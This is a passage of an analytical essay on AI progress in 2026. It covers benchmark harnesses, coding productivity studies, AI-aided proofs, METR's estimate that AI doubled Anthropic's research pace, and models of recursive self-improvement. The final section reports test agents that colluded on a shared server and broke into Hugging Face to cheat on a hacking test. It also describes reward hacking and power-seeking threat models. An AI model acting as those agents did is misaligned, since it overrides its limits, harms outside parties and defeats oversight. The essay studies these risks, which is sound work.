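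The standard harness treats every company's model alike, so it is better for comparing them. The other harness comes closer to showing what a customer could get out of Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on that harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. On the same harness, Astra's score was about eight times Sol's, instead of thirteen. The 7.8% also understated what Sol could do. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed a threefold improvement to keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if nobody has tried hard to raise the score.

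Faults in a benchmark can raise or lower a model's score. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that some tests reject correct solutions, which lowers scores, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises them. When a model passes a test that accepts only one of several correct solutions, it may be remembering that solution from training.

### More code, and somewhat more software

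Field studies avoid some of these problems by measuring what people produce with AI in their own jobs. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on how much AI its developers could use. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

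AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet started, give increases of about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically conclusive. Those methods probably understate the benefit if it grows with practice, as it seemed to here. The true size is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company was enthusiastic about AI and paid generously for it, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

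By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, but the main estimate of the gain in output is less than 50%. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster the work gets done, because developers also decide what to build, check the code and fit it into the existing software. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

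Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code that works today could still be hard to maintain next year.

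Earlier studies summarised by He and colleagues suggest that AI's effect on developers' speed depends heavily on the setting. In randomised trials on isolated tasks, developers finished 21% to 56% faster with AI, but experienced open-source developers working on real projects were 19% slower with it. These studies used older tools, so they are better evidence of the difference between isolated tasks and real projects than of what AI can do now.

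The gains seem to shrink again between writing code and getting it to users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Some of the extra code may have been worth little. But downloads also depend on how much new software people want and have time to use, so they might not rise even if AI wrote excellent programs.

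In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested work closer to the extinction argument. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol.

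Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. Even if agents produced acceptable research half the time, both projects would be rejected one time in four. The study is more informative about which part of the work went wrong. The agents could carry out a research project from start to finish, but people who knew the question well rejected the finished work.

### The mathematics of 2026

The strongest evidence that test results do carry over comes from mathematics, because the problems were real and had no known answers to leak. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems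 that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians working on the problem accused the company of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated one argument and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts. The three withdrawals are a tiny share of the total, but they reflect only the errors that people found within a day.

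About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all of these proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, though he did not understand them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more concerned about the results without a Lean proof. He expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

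Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If there were at least 2,000 failures against 372 successes, the success rate was at most:

372 ÷ 2,372 ≈ 16%

A rate that low would be useless in a hospital, but it was enough to produce hundreds of new results in mathematics, where a failed attempt can be discarded with little lost beyond the computing time. OpenAI says each published result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

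### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function have a real part of one half. If so, the frequency of prime numbers never differs too much from what is expected. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which is too much for anyone to read.

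Independent checks support the proof. The maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified it a day later (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted earlier, and not an easier statement that looks similar. Several proof checkers, some written by outside contributors and in different programming languages, accepted the reasoning. A bug in one checker is unlikely to recur in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

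Sutherland ran his own checks at MIT and found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no other unproven assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not mean that anyone has found a mistake. A week after the certification, Datta's *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (2026) reported that one team had shortened the code to about 76,000 lines and also found it correct.

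It is less clear how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach and credited Claude with rapid progress near the end. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge is an expert in number theory, so the proof does not show that Claude would have found the approach by itself. The announcement also did not name the version of Claude. OpenAI's manuscripts are some evidence that models can also choose research directions. Some of the questions in them were very specific or went against expert opinion, and several mathematicians suspected that the model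 had posed them, rather than anyone at the company. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked about this.

Some critics deny that the result is much of an achievement. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share, follow and learn from. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner who had guessed in October that a solution might come in 2050, said that "we’ve learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but their complaint is almost irrelevant to a forecast of what AI can do, because a method that makes the next AI model more capable will work whether or not anyone understands it.

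### Which gaps matter for extinction

Slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow research inside AI companies. In the study by He and colleagues, AI helped most in newer repositories and among the developers who used it most heavily, which suggests that the gains at AI companies could also be larger than at a bank with decades of old code. AI companies can also run an experiment a hundred times and keep the one success, if they can recognise it.

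Success is easy to recognise in some parts of AI research, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster or a new training method lowers a model's error rate. It is much harder to tell which experiment is worth running, or whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering but produced research that experts rejected, which suggests that agents' judgement was weaker than their engineering in mid-2026.

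That weakness limits the speed-up but leaves room for a large one. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time on a research project, AI does it ten times as fast, and people do everything else at the old speed. The project then takes:

0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 10 = 0.46 of the original time

Research would go about 2.2 times as fast. Even if engineering took no time, research would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% of the work would remain. The shares are invented, but they show why AI systems' poor judgement is a much better argument against full automation than against a substantial acceleration. An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve at the remaining 40% too.

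Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof is a warning that the methods behind it should generalise to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, takes that possibility seriously but also considers that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

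Both could be true, since a computer can't grade a wedding plan. The weaker point in Yudkowsky's argument is the word "test". Lean can check every step of a proof exactly, while a machine learning experiment can tie up expensive computers for weeks and give an ambiguous result. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI can do extraordinary work when feedback is cheap and exact, but weaker evidence about research where feedback is expensive and ambiguous. The proof also came sooner than superforecasters expected. Williams reports that they had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

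Low success rates were good enough for mathematics, but they would still protect people against a secret takeover, because one failure could expose the plan. However, no tool like Lean can certify that a new model has the goals its developers intended. If AI speeds up the work that computers can check, models could become more capable much faster than anyone learns to control them. Developers would then have more to inspect and less time to inspect it. At the company He and colleagues studied, where the stakes were far lower, the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

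## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up the work of the companies that build it. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company's models now improve about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. An intelligence explosion would also require each gain to bring about the next, so that progress kept accelerating without matching growth in staff or computing power. Neither company's data settle whether that will happen.

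### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains researcher Tom Davidson's model of how AI could speed up its own development. The process begins with a programming assistant that does perhaps 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 5% or 50%, and one that could do everything people do would do all of it. Davidson predicted fast progress without sudden jumps, with about three years between AI able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do 100%. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

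The loop sustains itself only if better software adds to research capacity faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. Software efficiency here means the amount of useful AI work a company gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the company doubles its total research effort to date.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the AI workforce, because the same computers do twice as much work. If *r* is 2, the next doubling of efficiency needs only 41% more cumulative effort. Each round therefore takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in 0.71 of the time. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple for every doubling of efficiency. Each round takes four times as much effort as the last, and the doubled workforce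 needs twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the rounds go like this:

| Doubling of efficiency | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| All four | 31 months | 4 years | 15 years |

Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress driven by AI labour alone therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1, and slows without ever stopping if *r* is below 1.

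With *r* at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months, which is impossible for a real system. At some point researchers would run out of easy improvements and *r* would fall. How long *r* stays above 1 therefore matters as much as whether it starts above 1. Three rapid doublings would make the software 8 times as efficient, and ten would make it about 1,000 times as efficient.

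*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper that Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed on METR's website, also separates these two questions. It models how AI may accelerate AI research, and then whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain that acceleration. A company could see a large speed-up from AI and still have an *r* below 1.

### Experiments, and the work people still do

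The table assumes that labour is the only thing research needs. AI researchers also run experiments, and a doubled AI workforce on the same computers doesn't have twice as many chips to experiment with. Let *a* be the fraction of each doubling of labour that becomes a doubling of effective research effort. If *a* is 1, experiments impose no limit. If it is 0.5, twice as much labour gives only 41% more effective effort. The loop now accelerates only if:

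*a* × *r* > 1

If *r* is 1.5 and experiments don't limit progress, successive doublings take 12, 9.5 and 7.6 months, which leads to an explosion. With the same research opportunities but *a* at 0.5, they take 12, 13.5 and 15.1 months, so progress slows down.

Buying more computers would sustain progress in both cases, but that takes money and factories. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in its September report on research acceleration. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company thinks computing power could limit progress more as other bottlenecks ease, and that tasks that are hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time.

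Researchers disagree about the size of that second constraint. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that Anthropic's growing code output suggests its researchers are more than twice as productive with AI. He gave this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. A commenter on his post noted that if other work takes half of a researcher's time and is a strict bottleneck, useful code can at most double. If a company's code output more than doubles, then either its bottleneck is looser than that or it is writing a lot of code it doesn't need.

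A single improvement in research tools also can't produce lasting acceleration. If a laboratory's cumulative research effort doubles every year and AI then permanently doubles its productivity, its software improves 1.58 times as fast as before in the first year, but only 1.22, 1.10 and 1.05 times as fast in the next three. The speedup fades because the accumulated total also grows, so each year's effort adds a smaller proportion to it. AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the higher pace.

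### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. METR's list of what Anthropic provided, reproduced by Mowshowitz, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, code output, spending on AI agents, and documents about Claude's autonomous research. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share.

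METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. The data include three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 and finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported a factor of 1.7 before the newest of these results were available.

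After considering its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR had previously thought such an acceleration unlikely, because further improvements get harder to find and progress has depended heavily on growing computing power. Most of those who worked on the project came to accept the estimate, but some disagreement remained.

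METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic's pace without the additional help from AI would have been:

1 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 1.18

AI would then have raised the pace from 1.18 to 1.9, or by about 60%. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might explain why the acceleration began, but not why it lasted.

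The published evidence that AI is the main cause of the acceleration is fairly thin. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but the timing alone can't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed in October 2025. Anthropic employees told METR that they can now try many more ideas. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and one person's productivity is different from the pace of a whole company.

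Others had already objected to this kind of survey. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions were too coarse. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it.

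METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments or data would halt further progress in the next 12 months. This may be its most important finding about the feedback loop, but METR isn't confident in it. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and might have changed again with another month of access.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks. METR, which had given Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, says the public now has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating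 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". He added that many of METR's conclusions match his own.

Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic had more at stake. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome a finding that its research had doubled in speed. But the same finding could also trigger costly safety commitments, so its incentives were mixed.

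### How well the twofold estimate holds up

The philosopher Toby Ord reads Anthropic's scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, the trend in scores is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were just the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously.

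Comparing Anthropic with its rivals instead of its own past also gives a lower figure.

| How the comparison is made | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, all its models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Ord's allowance for a jump at Mythos | About 1.4 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
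| METR's judgement on all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with other companies, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the acceleration should end once it has caught up. Rodriguez reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him of it.

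The index could overstate or understate progress. It measures tasks that a computer or another language model can grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. But scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated even as AI helped to solve famous problems, which suggests that the index misses some real progress. The set of evaluations used to calculate it also changes. The newsletter post *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that all the scores on the new plot shifted slightly.

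Almost all of these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's progress has very probably accelerated. The size of the speedup is less certain. At 1.4 times the old rate, a year brings almost five months of extra progress, while at 2.8 times it brings almost 22.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

A doubled overall pace implies that research itself has sped up by more than that. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growing computing power (an invented share), and that this half has not accelerated. To double the total, the other half must run at three times its old speed:

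0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

This gives a rough way to estimate *a*, the fraction of each doubling of labour that becomes effective effort. If employees really were 12 times as productive and AI caused the whole acceleration, a twelvefold gain in labour produced a threefold gain in research:

*a* = log 3 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.44

An explosion would then need an *r* above 2.3. If the true gain in productivity was only fourfold, *a* is 0.79, and an *r* above 1.3 would be enough. For a given pace of progress, the feedback loop appears weaker when employees claim larger productivity gains, because more extra labour was needed to produce the same progress. The calculation leaves out any delay between doing research and seeing its effect in a finished model, and such a delay could hide some of the effect.

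A year at double speed is also roughly what one would expect if AI had given research a strong boost that will fade. In that case, Anthropic's growth should drift back towards its old rate in 2027 unless AI's help keeps increasing. If instead *a* × *r* is above 1 and AI does most of the work, the growth rate should rise further. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen again. That is some evidence for the second possibility, but its strength depends on data that Anthropic has not released.

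AI currently speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI working alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes the present stage as one of autonomous agents, which run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It places "closing the loop", when agents could build and train models themselves, in the future but gives no date.

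Anthropic measures this change by the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to about a quarter in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and possibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and Claude's progress on the quarter that is easiest to hand over may be a poor predictor of its progress on the hardest quarter.

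### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 describes the work itself in more detail. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, a larger gain in proportion than the doubling on tasks of two to four hours. The kind of work mattered even more than its length:

| Task | Agents' success rate without help |
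|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Even work that an agent reports as finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct.

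OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. This could raise the average success rate without any improvement in the model. At the rates in the table, the average is 52% if tasks are split evenly between monitoring runs and writing code for finished models, but 65.5% if three-quarters are monitoring. People may also give better models harder tasks, in which case the averages understate the improvement.

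OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at the company's list prices, up from $1,500 in September. Each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays every day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

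The first of those answers implies that 60 people with agents would get about as much done as 100 without them, making each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is far below the twelvefold gain in Anthropic's polls. The models and questions differed, but people probably think harder when asked about giving up colleagues than when asked to name a multiple.

People still supplied most of the main ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, researchers in the same area developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after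 Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models.

These are recollections from a handful of people, and Codex contributed in only one area. But choosing ideas is the part of research where human judgement has seemed hardest to replace, so a first contribution there matters more than another rise in the number of agents. One pretraining researcher still thought himself the better judge of which ideas are worth pursuing, but was not at all confident that this would last.

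### Why the two companies' figures differ

On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio is:

16.4 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.17

The 17% increase and METR's 90% are measured against different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past from 2024 to 2025, when its growth may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's figure describes the frontier, and Epoch AI's covers a period in which models were already improving much faster than before 2024. Some of the periods also overlap, which pulls the ratio towards 1. When METR included other companies' models, its estimate of the increase fell from 90% to 40%, which removes more than half of the gap.

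Unreleased models explain another part. Anthropic's figure was 1.7 without the newest of them. The two companies also choose their own tests, and progress looks slower on a set with many nearly saturated benchmarks than on one with many hard problems.

The rest of the gap may reflect a real difference, as Anthropic might get more research out of its agents. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, though a short pause would have little effect on a trend of more than a year. The figures of 1.17 and 1.9 are compatible, since different analyses of Anthropic's benchmarks alone range from 1.1 to 2.9. Together they suggest that the company METR examined has accelerated more than the frontier as a whole.

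### A sceptic's question and a forecast for 2028

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam argued that agents' success on real research tasks at OpenAI had stayed flat while their benchmark scores climbed. OpenAI's November figures count against this, because success on long tasks more than doubled between March and October, although changes in delegation may account for some of the rise. The ECI scores of publicly available models still lend his doubts some support, as they have followed a steady trend.

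In the same month, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on how fast AI might come to automate AI research. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations put the automation of months-long research projects at around mid-2028, but they did not present this date as a firm prediction. Their agreement is notable because they include senior people at rival companies and academics who have warned about those companies.

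OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. If one fits METR's kind of curve to its two lengths of task, taking three and six hours as their midpoints, agents succeeded half the time on tasks of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. That is one doubling every five months. A project of three working months, or about 500 hours, is further away by:

log₂(500 ÷ 2.4) ≈ 7.7 doublings

At the same rate, agents would reach it around the end of 2029. Reaching it by mid-2028 would require a doubling about every two and a half months. The estimate extrapolates very far from two data points, but it gives an idea of how much progress on real work would have to accelerate for the earlier date to be right. A strong feedback loop could cause that acceleration.

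### Why forecasters changed their minds

Kokotajlo had already predicted such a loop, so METR's report mainly affected his dates. METR found that the overall pace of progress had doubled in October 2026. On the earlier assumption that half of all progress comes from computing power, this means research was moving at three times its old speed, which *AI 2027* did not forecast until January 2027. His group's forecasting model had also assigned a very low probability to an effect of this size by November. Together, these differences explain why he moved his dates earlier, though most of the surprise comes from a single company's data.

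Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Her forecast of superintelligence within a year also assumes that the speed-up compounds.

Greenblatt had expected a much smaller effect in 2026 and said he had been seriously wrong. Because of the report, he now considers superintelligence within one to two years considerably more likely. It was reasonable for him to revise his view of the pace of research, since he had made a specific prediction and it failed. But that prediction was about AI's current effect, so its failure is only weak evidence about *r* and doesn't establish that the loop will sustain itself long enough to produce a superintelligence.

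Mowshowitz changed his estimates only slightly. He had expected a result like METR's, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. People inside the companies had also been warning of short timelines for months, and he asks why anyone assumed that their private information was inconsistent with those warnings. He takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence is stronger than the published evidence. In his view, readers who already believed the insiders should find little new in the report, but those who had discounted them, perhaps because of their financial interests, have more reason to revise their estimates because METR does not share those interests.

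### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has committed to stronger precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, Rodriguez reports.

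A difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, so the August data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A company that can locate a threshold only to within a factor of about two needs to begin the precautions that depend on it well before its best estimate reaches that threshold.

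On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, including where it stood against its safety policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects of its next models, and that it is evaluating the implications.

Outsiders may get a better view of future developments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, though the architecture of Anthropic's models is off limits. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing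 the redacted material.

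## Do AI systems act against their developers' intentions?

AI systems repeatedly acted against their developers' intentions in 2026, mostly while companies or governments were testing their hacking skills. In the largest case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test, though many had written in their reasoning that this was not allowed. The incidents are strong evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their developers did not intend, and weaker evidence that they acquire power while doing so. There is much less evidence that they resist people who try to stop them.

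### What the argument for extinction needs

The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on a system that pursues a goal its developers did not intend, resists correction, and acquires power to achieve that goal. Evidence that a system does one of these things is not evidence that it does the others.

| Element | What would show it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended goal | The system works steadily towards an outcome its developers did not want | It makes a mistake, or acts on false information |
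| Resistance to correction | It evades, deceives or obstructs people who try to stop or change it | It carries on because nobody has tried to stop it |
| Power as a means | It gains access, money or influence because these are widely useful | It uses only the tools its task calls for |

OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to go round in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Its goal was unintended, but it did not gain power or resist anyone. A system can also resist correction while pursuing the goal its developers chose, for example if a security program misidentifies an engineer as an intruder and locks her out.

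The elements could still occur together, since power helps with almost any goal. Grace notes exceptions, such as goals that are easily satisfied or concern only the near future. How far into the future a system's goals extend and how easily they are satisfied therefore matter as much as whether its developers intended them.

### The evidence in 2023

Hadshar's 2023 review found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. One database listed more than 70 examples, though most of the clear ones came from games and other artificial settings. The review found much less evidence that systems learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. The few examples were harmless and open to interpretation.

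The review found no public example of misaligned power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense. Hadshar interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptical about the danger. Several said experiments accounted for only a small part of their concern. But one study in the review suggested the problem might grow. When developers specified a goal badly, more capable systems strayed further from the intended one, sometimes abruptly.

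### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared server.

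Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files posted there in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

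If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board where agents met, so only a small share joined the attack. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

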